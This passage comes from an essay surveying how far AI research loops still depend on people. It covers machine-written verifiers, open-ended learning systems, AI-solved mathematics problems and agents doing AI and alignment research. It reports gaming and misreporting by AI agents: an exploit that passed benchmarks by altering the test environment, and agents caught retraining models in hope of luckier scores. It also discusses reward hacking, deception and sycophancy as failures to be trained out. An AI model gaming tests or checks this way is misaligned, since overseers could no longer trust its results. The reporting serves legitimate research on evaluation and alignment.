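The remedy works because the designers know that the proxy leaves out slow solutions. Often nobody has written down what a proxy leaves out. A coding test may not measure whether other programmers can maintain the code, and a rating model may reward medical advice for sounding confident. More computing time does not reveal such a gap, and a second automatic check reveals it only if it measures the missing quality. This is the strongest argument for recurring human checks, since each round of optimisation may exploit a gap that no one had thought of. The argument depends on people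 noticing those gaps before a machine can, which is an empirical question.

### Machines that write the verifiers

In late 2026 two teams reported attempts to automate the writing of verifiers, which is part of the task term of human hours.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) opens with evidence that human-written verifiers can be unreliable. When 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI drew 500 tasks from those that passed the screening, but a year later researchers found that 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong solutions. One exploit scored 100% on that set and on two other benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the tests ran inside an environment that the agent could alter.

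Veritas is a set of additions to a coding agent. The agent receives a task and its starting environment and writes a verifier, a program that will later judge attempts at the task, without seeing a reference solution or any attempts. The first addition is a list of the evidence the verifier will have, so that it tests only for things it can observe. If an agent attempting the task says it has cancelled a booking but the final state of the database contradicts this, the verifier goes by the database. The second is a searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations, since task descriptions often leave out requirements that everyone in a field takes for granted. The third is a set of nine principles for writing verifiers, such as accepting a correct result even if its form is unexpected.

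The team compared the verdicts with those of the official verifiers, after removing tasks where the official verdict looked unsound. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when the verdicts always match and 0 when they match only as often as chance would predict. Every agent used the same language model, GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary coding agents |
|---|---|---|
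| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The team had used tasks from the first two benchmarks while designing Veritas, so the last two are the fairer test. If half of the attempts were good and the verifier passed half, a kappa of 0.47 would mean it agreed with the official verdict about 73% of the time. The three additions also helped another agent, Claude Code, whose score on Terminal-Bench rose from 0.24 to 0.59.

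Ordinary agents did badly mainly because they often failed to deliver a verifier at all in complicated environments. When they did deliver one, it mostly erred by rejecting correct work, which harms a training loop less than accepting incorrect work. Verus, the proof tool in Propose, Solve, Verify, also rejects some correct programs, and that loop still improved. But most attempts in the Veritas tests were reference solutions, damaged copies of them, or runs in which nothing had happened. They did not come from a system trained to satisfy the verifier, which is where reward hacking usually appears.

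Zhang and colleagues also used an improvement loop on Veritas itself. In each of 32 rounds, a model or a researcher proposed one change. The loop kept a change only if it improved agreement with the official verdicts on tasks set aside for testing, and it kept four of the 32. The machine-written verifiers therefore improved through comparison with verifiers that people had written and checked.

In *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to do without such official verdicts. Their system, UCoE, handles requests with no single right answer. A language model writes several candidate verifiers, each a program that scores an answer on a list of criteria. To compare them, the system damages an answer in one known way, for instance by leaving out required content, adding an unsupported claim or inserting irrelevant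 material. It then checks which verifiers score the original higher than the damaged version.

UCoE selects the verifier that does best on its weakest type of damage. If pⱼ is the share of correct choices for type j, the quantity it maximises is

¼ × minⱼ (2pⱼ − 1)

A verifier that is right 75% of the time on all three types scores 0.125, so it is chosen over one that is right 95% of the time on two types and 60% on the third, which scores 0.05 despite its higher average. The chosen verifier finds one weakness in each draft answer, guides a single revision, and determines whether to use the revision and whether to save the lesson. Periodically, the model writes new verifiers based on what went wrong in recent tasks, and a new one replaces the current one only if it scores higher on the same damaged pairs.

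Across six benchmarks, UCoE's answers had an average preference rate over the same model's direct answers of 59.0% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 57.2% with a 27-billion-parameter model, where 50% would mean no difference. On three benchmarks with checkable answers, the average score rose from 36.1% to 38.5%. Most of the gain came from revising the current answer, and a smaller part came from letting the verifier change. The loop produced these modest gains without changing the model's parameters.

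Damaging an answer on purpose produces a reliable label without a rater, because the damaged version is known to be worse. But the labels cover only the kinds of damage the system uses. Xu and colleagues note that success on the constructed pairs carries over only if the damage resembles the errors in real revisions. People chose the three general types of damage, and the model added others by comparing its answers with those of a larger model. The pairs then stayed fixed while the verifiers changed, so a verifier could not be marked down for missing a fault that none of the pairs contained.

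| System | Data | Problems | Checks | Learning algorithm | Choice of results | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veritas, 2026 | Human text; 19,603 rules from existing collections | People: existing benchmarks | Verifiers that a model wrote, which the team scored against official ones from people | People, with some changes that a model proposed | Program, by agreement with the official verdicts | People |
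| UCoE, 2026 | Human text; the model's own answers and damaged copies | People: existing benchmarks | Verifiers that a model wrote and replaced, tested on fixed pairs | People; the model's parameters stayed fixed | The current verifier | People |

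## Arguments that problems and selection must come from outside, 2019 to 2026

Veritas and UCoE wrote their own verifiers, but both took their tasks from benchmarks that people had compiled. Even a loop with a perfect verifier needs problems to work on and a way to decide which results to build on. According to Chen and colleagues, Anthropic said in May 2026 that its models wrote most of the company's code while people still chose which problems mattered.

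### Judging a direction and noticing a question

Choosing what to work on takes two abilities, which Chen and colleagues call direction evaluation and direction generation. Evaluation means judging whether a proposed line of research is sound and worth funding. Generation means deciding what the candidate questions should be, and noticing when a question that still scores well is no longer worth answering.

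They treat only evaluation as a verification problem. Several teams have collected old proposals with expert reviewers' verdicts and measured how often a model agrees. Generation has no comparable set of right answers. A loop that is bad at generation can fall into frame lock-in, the failure described in the first section, and keep doing well on a question it should abandon, because none of its checks test whether the question is worth pursuing. For example, a loop could keep improving fax compression, with real gains that hold up on new documents, long after people had stopped sending faxes.

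The evidence that current systems fail in this way is thin. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which records of earlier failed attempts sped up agents' work but could also keep a capable agent stuck in the earlier approach. The survey suggests testing the ability directly, by giving systems stale or badly specified objectives and scoring whether they notice. Such a test could measure how much evidence a system needs before it gives up an outdated goal, or how often it correctly drops a line of work whose score is still rising. Nobody has built one, so it isn't known how well machines or people do this.

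The two abilities may also be less distinct than the survey describes. The value of a question usually becomes clear over time, through what its answer lets others do, which provides a late and noisy signal. Finding good questions may therefore be a verification problem with a very slow check, where people have to guess before the result is known, just as a machine would.

### The regress

A more general argument is that a loop will always need something from outside, however good its machinery. Salvaggio comes close to this when he says that something must change the signal a loop follows. The full argument has four steps.

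1. Unless a loop picks its problems at random, it picks them by some standard.
2. Either something outside the loop supplied that standard, or the loop chose it.
3. If the loop chose it, it did so by a further standard.
4. The loop has made only finitely many choices, so the chain has a first standard, which the loop did not choose.

In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues chose the difficulty reward that guided the proposer's choice of problems. They could have added a program to search for a better reward, as DiscoRL searched for learning rules, but that search would have needed its own score.

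The argument is sound, but it proves little about whether loops need people. It shows that a loop has a first standard, and a single standard can serve for as long as the loop runs. In the first section's sum of human hours, setting that standard falls under the purpose term, and people may have to spend those hours only once. The argument also doesn't require a person to supply the standard. One loop could inherit its standard from another, and the chain could start with a process that follows no standard, such as blind variation followed by survival.

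A first standard can also be broad enough to rank questions that nobody has thought of yet. Chen and colleagues mention a formal theory in which a task is interesting if working on it is likely to help the learner compress what it knows, that is, describe it more briefly. Somebody has to write that definition, but the definition doesn't refer to people. It may or may not pick the questions that people care about.

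The argument needs two more premises to show that human input will be needed repeatedly. The first is that any standard written in advance will eventually meet cases its writers did not foresee and produce bad answers. This is plausible, and it is why countries with carefully drafted laws still need courts. The second is that only people can then repair the standard. This is a claim about what machines can do, and it doesn't follow from the regress.

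Salvaggio offers some support for the second premise. He argues that agents with the same training provide little variety, so the tasks they select converge. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which conversations between language models drifted towards the same few patterns whatever the topic, and the problems R-Zero generated for its own training also became less varied. But the needed variety could come from a laboratory instrument or a model with different training rather than from people.

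### POET: a loop that builds its own obstacle courses

Researchers in open-ended learning have tried to build loops that never run out of worthwhile problems. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program from Uber's AI laboratory that invents obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while training the walkers to cross them.

1. POET keeps a collection of pairs, each made up of a course and a walker that practises on it. It starts with nearly flat ground.
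2. From time to time it copies a course whose walker is doing well and alters the copy slightly, for instance by widening a gap or raising a stump.
3. It throws away new courses that the current walkers find too easy or too hard, and prefers those that differ most from courses it has already made.
4. It tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

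Some of the courses that POET made and solved were too hard for a walker that trained on them from the start. Training on a series of gradually harder courses that led straight to them didn't work either. The successful walkers had reached them indirectly, by way of other courses. In one case, a walker on flat ground had settled into shuffling along on one knee. Its descendant on a course with stumps had to stand up to get over them, and when POET moved that descendant back to flat ground, it outperformed the original walker.

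POET had an advantage over a designer who picks each problem for its apparent relevance to the goal, because few people would set a course with stumps to improve walking on flat ground. But people had supplied the walker's body, the physics and the reward for moving forward. They had also fixed the kinds of obstacle, the limits of difficulty and the way differences between courses were measured. POET could make stumps higher and gaps wider, but it could not add a new kind of obstacle, such as a door.

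*Enhanced POET* (2020) relaxed two of these choices. Small evolving networks generated the terrain, which allowed far more shapes, and novelty was no longer measured by stumps and gaps. A course now counted as new if the existing walkers ranked differently on it than on earlier courses. The original program eventually ran short of new courses it could solve. The enhanced one kept finding them for as long as its designers ran it, but every course still tested only walking.

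### OMNI and the meaning of "interesting"

Allowing more kinds of problem creates another difficulty, because most possible problems are dull. A household robot could practise putting a cup down one centimetre further to the left, then another centimetre, and learn something each time. A rule that favours tasks on which the learner is making progress will not exclude such tasks.

In 2023 Jenny Zhang, working with three of POET's designers, proposed taking the missing standard from a language model. Their system, OMNI, prompts the model with the tasks an agent can already do and has it pick which others would be interesting to learn next. It combines these answers with a measure of the agent's progress. The team tested OMNI in a simple survival game to which they had added many repetitive and impossible tasks. Agents trained with it learned more than agents trained on random tasks or on tasks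 chosen by progress alone.

In OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness), people still supplied the game, the tests of success and, in the main experiments, the list of tasks. More importantly, they supplied the standard for what was interesting, which the model learned from human text. No person had to rate any task, so the item term was zero. But OMNI relied on stored human input, as Absolute Zero did through its base models, and this input could go out of date. A model trained on what people found interesting up to 2023 may be a poor guide to a field that has changed completely since then.

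In 2024, Edward Hughes, Schaul and other colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to define precisely an endless supply of good problems or discoveries. They define open-endedness relative to an observer who sees a system's products one after another. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

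- Novelty: however much the observer has seen, later products keep getting harder to predict. For every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnability: seeing more of the earlier products makes a given later one easier to predict. For some t′ between t and T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

A clock fails the novelty condition because anyone who understands it can predict every later reading. A stream of random digits fails both conditions, because later digits are no harder to predict than earlier ones and studying the stream doesn't help predict them. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human Go players because it surprised them and they learned from it, but only within Go. They argue that any superhuman general AI would have to be open-ended.

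The definition requires an observer, but the observer need not be human or intervene. Someone has to choose how the observer measures error, and that choice determines what counts as interesting. One observer could therefore find a system endlessly inventive while another finds it tedious. Hughes and colleagues have a reason to make the observer human, because they want people to be able to follow and steer the results. That reason concerns usefulness and safety, and a loop could meet the mathematical definition without a human observer.

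### Evolution and science had no designer

*Enhanced POET* takes biological evolution as its model. Giraffes and caterpillars solve the problem of reaching high leaves in different ways, and evolution has kept producing new forms for billions of years. No one chose the problems or the standard, because selection happened through some organisms leaving more descendants than others. This refutes the idea that the regress must end in a person or any other chooser.

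However, evolution was never a closed loop. Weather, disease and other organisms affected which organisms survived in each generation, and this selection kept adding new information. Evolution is also the only case we know of, and a biased one, because nobody would be here to make the comparison if life on Earth had stalled at bacteria. We don't know how often that has happened elsewhere.

Evolution also isn't directed at anything people would recognise as improvement. Tapeworms, for example, thrive without a gut. A developer who set up a similar process without a standard of their own would get whatever persisted in its environment, which might not be what they wanted.

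Human science is a closer comparison because it has direction. Scientists inherited some questions, dropped others and invented new ones, by standards that changed along the way, and no one outside humanity guided them. Supporters of the structural position therefore have to say what people contribute that a community of machines could not. Contact with the world doesn't distinguish the two, because machines can run experiments. Having needs is a better candidate. Much of science grew out of illness, hunger, navigation and war, and people had reason to notice when a line of work stopped helping, because they suffered the consequences. A loop could receive reports of such needs as data, but it would not have those needs itself.

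### Mathematics in 2026: machines answer, people had asked

Mathematics depends less on daily needs than most subjects and has the best verifiers. In 2026 it also became the first science in which machines could solve many of the leading open problems. These systems proved theorems rather than retraining themselves, but they show whether a very strong solver still needs people to supply its questions.

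djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months before December, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value.

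People posed all of these problems, often long ago. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists conjectures that mathematicians resolved with AI and the year each was proposed. The list includes Chudnovsky's conjecture from 1981, Demailly's from 1982 and Talagrand's convolution conjecture from 1989.

Such lists could hardly have included questions posed by machines. djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them, and *Q* (2026), an analysis of how far AI has accelerated discovery, uses older collections, such as Hilbert's problems. A question that a machine posed in September would not have had time to appear on any of them. The counts therefore show that machines can answer human questions very well, but they don't measure how well machines can pose their own.

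People had also worked out what some of the questions meant. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved his conjectured answer. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician calls this the first famous open problem that AI solved without human intervention after receiving the problem. But Erdős posed hundreds of others, some of them unclearly. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom collected them on a website and worked out the most sensible version of each. A proof checker can't choose that version, because it takes the statement as given.

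The same gap appeared on a larger scale in October, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so around 9% led to a published result. The model solved 63% of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27%. Of the results, 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

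The special cases involved a small act of problem selection, because someone or something had to decide which part of a problem to settle for. The model may have made that decision, but OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much its instructions guided the choice.

A person clearly made some of the choices in the work on the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account. He began in an easier setting and then steered the search towards another, where he thought he could combine two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that he considers crucial. It isn't known whether Claude would have changed the setting without him, or how much longer it would have taken.

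If good problems can come only from people, a shortage of problems may soon hold mathematics back. At the rate of those six months, the 68 problems left in the top 100 would last about 13 months. The supply will probably last longer, because the remaining problems are likely to be harder and answers raise new questions. Still, in half a year machines used up a third of a stock that took people more than a century to build. Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *PatternMiner*, expect "conjecture scarcity" to follow what the mathematician Terence Tao calls "proof abundance".

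### Questions that machines have posed

Mathematicians have worked on machine-made questions before. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti to generate conjectured inequalities between numerical properties of graphs (networks of points joined by lines). In 1988 Fan Chung proved one of them. It states that in any connected graph, the average distance between two points is at most the size of the largest set of points with no two joined directly. Other mathematicians later published dozens of papers about Graffiti's conjectures.

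Fajtlowicz chose the properties that Graffiti could compare. He later gave it a rule for avoiding dull conjectures, which kept a new one only if it gave more information about at least one stored graph than all the earlier ones did. A very simple program could therefore pose questions that people found worth their time, within a narrow field that a person had defined.

Language models can work in a much wider field. *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) used them to write research problems in differential geometry. One model proposed a problem, another criticised it, and they repeated this until the critic accepted the problem. Chen and Jiang supplied 200 research directions and the criteria that a good problem should show foresight, connect different fields and be simple to state. The models produced 665 problems. Chen and Jiang judged that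 many were new and valuable but "not so exciting", and that none resembled the Poincaré conjecture.

One of the two printed examples concerns exotic spheres, which are spheres topologically but have a different smooth structure. The problem is whether one can be the "soul", or compact core, of a larger space that is nowhere negatively curved. In that form, the question has a known answer. Detlef Gromoll and Wolfgang Meyer found an exotic sphere with no negative curvature in 1974, and extending it along a straight line gives such a space. Another part of the problem, about twisted versions of the construction, is harder. The critic had instructions to reject known results and catch logical flaws, but it evidently missed that this answer was known, so the experiment is as much evidence of weak evaluation as of weak generation.

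PatternMiner got further by testing its ideas. Zeng and colleagues gave the agent broad objectives drawn from five problems on a well-known list by the mathematician Richard Stanley. The agent computed examples, trained small models on them, looked inside those models for patterns and turned the patterns into conjectures. It then searched for counterexamples and, when it found none, could try to write a proof. It obtained new results on four of the five problems, proved some of its own conjectures and left two new ones open.

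People had to intervene at one important point. The agent was studying tests for when certain whole numbers in geometry, called Schubert structure constants, equal zero. One version of the test saves computation by keeping only some of the dimensions. The agent looked for cases that needed five dimensions, then six, then seven. Zeng and colleagues told it to look for a construction that would work at every size, and it found one, which proves that no fixed number of dimensions is always enough.

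Chen and colleagues describe this failure. Each step from five to six to seven was progress by the agent's measure, but the better question was whether the sequence ever stopped. On the other hand, the correction took only one very general instruction ("look for the pattern behind your examples"), which developers could put in a prompt. No prompt would have helped with another of the agent's results, which restricted how one conjecture could fail and became redundant when OpenAI settled the whole conjecture.

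| System | Data | Problems | Checks | Learning algorithm | Choice of results | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POET, 2019 | Its own practice | Program, by altering obstacles of kinds that people defined | Simulator that people built | People | Program, by difficulty, novelty and transfer | People |
| OMNI, 2023 | The agent's practice; human text behind the language model | Language model, mainly from tasks that people defined | Tests of success that people wrote | People | Language model's sense of interest, plus measured progress | People |
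| Chen and Jiang's agent, 2026 | Human text | Language model, within 200 directions from people | A second model, by people's criteria; then people | People; the models stayed fixed | People | People |
| PatternMiner, 2026 | Human text; examples that the agent computed | Agent, within objectives from people | Mathematical software and a review of each proof | People, for the overall procedure; the agent chose its small models | Agent, with one decisive redirection by people | People |

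### Whether the result is what people want

The last column has never changed, perhaps for a reason unrelated to what machines can do. An input is technically necessary if the loop stops or loses direction without it, and normatively necessary if the loop would run well without it but only people could say whether the result was what they wanted.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a proof can satisfy a proof checker without fully achieving the aim of mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean and no ordinary paper. The work was finished by the proof checker's measure, and independent mathematicians confirmed this with several checkers the next day. But djbinder describes the aim of mathematics as furthering our understanding of formal structures, and by that measure a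 great deal of work remained.

Some mathematicians objected to the whole enterprise. Saunders (2026), in *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary*, reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, said in September that AI laboratories were optimising for the wrong thing. After OpenAI's October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has little patience with this complaint and imagines G. H. Hardy making it to Ramanujan, who sent him page after page of unexpected identities that were valuable even though no one had requested them.

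Aaronson still wants human understanding to stay central. He argues that if mathematicians understood the ideas in the new papers, they could do new things with them, though he adds that this holds only for those who aren't content to let AI do the understanding and applying as well. This reason is partly technical, and it would weaken if machines became better at applying the ideas. The Fields medallists' complaint, by contrast, is about the target, so no gain in performance could resolve it.

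A model might learn to predict what people want so well that asking them rarely changed anything. It would still be estimating a human input, and the estimate's accuracy would depend on what people wanted. People's wants also change once they see the results. Probably few mathematicians had settled views on mass-produced proofs before hundreds of such proofs existed. This gives people a reason to keep revising a loop's purpose, which the regress argument did not.

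Even if problems and selection must come from outside, people do not necessarily limit the loop's pace. An outdated objective does not lower the loop's own score, and the loop will continue without human approval of its direction unless developers or governments require that approval.

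## Experiments in leaving AI research to AI, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, several teams gave AI agents parts of AI research to do and measured how far the agents got without people. The tests differed in which parts people still did. In some, people defined a score for the agents to improve. In others, people gave the agents only a question and judged the answer at the end. A few tests only asked a model to make one decision that a researcher would normally make.

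### Searches with a fixed score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. People supply a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that runs and scores each candidate. A language model proposes edits, and the best-scoring versions become the basis for further edits. AutoML-Zero worked in much the same way, but its edits were random, whereas AlphaEvolve's come from a model trained on a great deal of human code. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has been used on scheduling, mathematical procedures and hardware code, and that it found a faster algorithm for multiplying matrices.

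DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up part of the code for training Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve itself uses, and that this shortened Gemini's training by about 1%. This recursive gain was small, and people had picked the code and written the evaluator.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, which applies the same idea to training a small language model. An agent edits the training script, trains the model for five minutes on a single graphics processor, checks one measure of quality and tries again. That allows twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight without supervision. In the first section's terms, the item term is zero, and the task term is the one-time human work of writing the script and choosing the measure.

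When experiments in this kind of loop need little compute, the agent can repeat a run to find out whether an apparent improvement was luck. Shi and colleagues point out that this stops working with large models, because every repeat is a full training run that ties up a cluster of processors.

### A-Evolve-Training: weeks of work without a person

Shi and colleagues at Amazon tested a loop at that larger scale. Over several weeks, their agents post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron family. Post-training is the further training that makes a base model useful. The task came from a public contest in which everyone starts with the same model and tries to make it better at logic puzzles. Each puzzle requires the model to work out a hidden rule, such as how one string of bits becomes another.

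1. People prepare a working copy of everything a run needs: the base model, the code that builds the training data, and the code for training and testing. This copy never changes, even when the agents find a better recipe.
2. In each round, eight identical agents start from fresh copies. One reruns the standard recipe to show how much scores vary by chance. Each of the others explores a different kind of change, such as the mix of training data or the learning schedule.
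3. The agents edit the code, launch the training jobs, repair failures, test the models and write up the results. They remember nothing from earlier rounds.
4. Another agent combines the eight reports with the scores from the contest's public leaderboard.
5. A "meta agent" rewrites the instructions for the next round and adds to a list of ideas that are not worth trying again. It follows a fixed set of rules that it cannot edit.

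This was the team's second design. The first resembled a human research group, with separate agents for data, training and evaluation, each passing on unfinished work. Unintended changes piled up along with the intended ones until nobody could tell which change had caused a result. People therefore worked out how to organise the loop before they left it to run on its own.

| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score | Main approach |
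|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.80 | The recipe that people had prepared |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Better training settings |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Combinations of earlier improvements |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | More training on the puzzles that looked weakest |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Rebalanced data and a reweighted way of choosing the final model |

The human recipe already scored 0.80. The agents' model scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the top human entry, and ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on June 1, 2026.

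The agents had been using the development score, which came from the team's own test puzzles, to decide what to improve. In the third round, equation puzzles looked like the obvious weakness, with scores stuck at around 0.65. The agents raised them to as much as 0.82, which pushed the overall development score to a record, but the leaderboard score barely moved. They then tried giving equation puzzles less weight, which lowered the score on those puzzles without lowering the leaderboard score. The meta agent concluded that the development score had become misleading, and in its next instructions it asked for changes that might lower that score while raising the leaderboard score.

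Shi and colleagues call this discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. But under the fixed rules it had been given, the leaderboard already outranked the development score, and a gap between the two was a warning. In Chojecki's terms, the loop had an internal score and received an external one, with an instruction about which to trust. Giving up a proxy when a better measure is available is useful, but it is easier than noticing that the better measure has itself stopped mattering, which escaping frame lock-in would require.

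The change of strategy gained one more point on the leaderboard, in a single campaign that nobody has repeated. The team also ran the system on Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, and the loop completed its work there too, but there were no human entries to compare the results with.

### Alignment failures that have a benchmark

Anthropic has run two experiments of this kind in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In the first, from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an open problem: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovers,

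(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. If the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 70% recovers half the gap.

Two researchers recovered 23% in about a week. Nine agents working in parallel then reached 97% after five more days and a total of 800 agent-hours, which Anthropic says cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges.

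The second experiment, published in August 2026, was broader. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours to train that behaviour out of a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and posted the result for the other four to build on.

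The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that the method closed. For example, raising a result from 0.6 to 0.9 out of 1 closes 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean is zero if any of the scores is zero, so a method that did well on two benchmarks but made no progress on a third scored zero overall.

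The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to new tests, so the varied benchmarks that people had assembled were an important input.

#### How strong was the human comparison?

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in the field to spend up to eight hours each on a proposal. The proposals covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one. The search took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On deception, the agents' methods closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human proposals, according to Anthropic.

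The conditions favoured the agents, which could test a method, see its score and try again, while the people submitted one idea and never saw a result. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. Averages overstate the agents' lead on deception, where their best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues see the results as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would build the benchmarks, agents would search, and people would refine what the agents find.

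In a second comparison, the team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so a researcher's starting idea made no measurable difference on these tasks. But both groups had read the same published papers, and the papers mattered. In a single run without the literature review, the agents closed 20.7% of the sycophancy gap instead of 29.4%. Of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% followed one published technique. The literature is also human input, like a base model's training text, and people add to it every week.

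The agents were supposed to leave the models' general abilities intact, but the check for this was loose. It rejected a method only if scores dropped by more than chance could explain, which with the samples used meant about 11 to 13 points on a test of following precise instructions. All ten winning methods passed, even though scores on that test fell for every one of them, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. This may partly be noise, though noise would not usually lower all ten scores. A monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents retraining the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

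The last test came closest to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of a more capable model, Opus 4.8, that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full process, reached 72%. The weaker model had done most of one measurable part of preparing its successor, using tests that people had defined.

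### Two research questions without a score

Much of AI research has no numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to test AI on this kind of research. The usual approach is to submit AI-written papers to a conference and count the acceptances, but developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers also disagree a great deal. When the NeurIPS conference repeated its review process with a second committee, that committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

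Kirgis and colleagues instead used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a tabular-data model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. They gave the central question of each paper to an agent, Claude Opus 4.8, which could not have seen the findings because they were not online. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and access to the open web. The papers' authors then graded its answers as they would conference submissions.

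Both authors rejected the results. On a scale of one to six, the personas paper got a 2 and the data-shift paper a 1.

Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that an agent would get stuck on a technical error. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem except one, a fault in the software around them. They also began with sensible hypotheses, which the researchers said resembled their own early ideas.

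Both runs went wrong after their first experiments disappointed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent dismissed six approaches in its first fourteen hours, mostly because of small tests on artificial data. It then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to a general impossibility "a huge leap". The agent had 110 hours left before the original deadline but never changed course. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

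The agents misjudged quality, but they also kept building on work they had been told was poor. They had AI reviewers for their drafts, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in some fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the human authors, although it mixed them with trivial ones and tended to call a paper a weak reject when the experts thought it was hopeless. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Of the five parts of a loop, selection was the main one at fault. Neither agent wrote a good paper, so it is unknown whether the AI reviewers could recognise one.

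People intervened three times, to repair the software fault, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. None of these interventions gave the agents a research idea. A rerun of the data-shift question used a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software. It had most of the same faults, but this agent found real data to work with and used its whole budget in two days instead of leaving some unused.

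Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own solutions in mind and knew that a machine had written the papers. The design also required the agent to deliver a paper, so it could not simply report failure. Some of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Still, neither grader considered the agent's work a near miss.

### Matching one human invention

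In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported a scored test that required a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the task, which was to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. For comparison, the researchers used SDPO, a method people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper.

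On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method gave 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time. The gain seems to have come from copying methods the model already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

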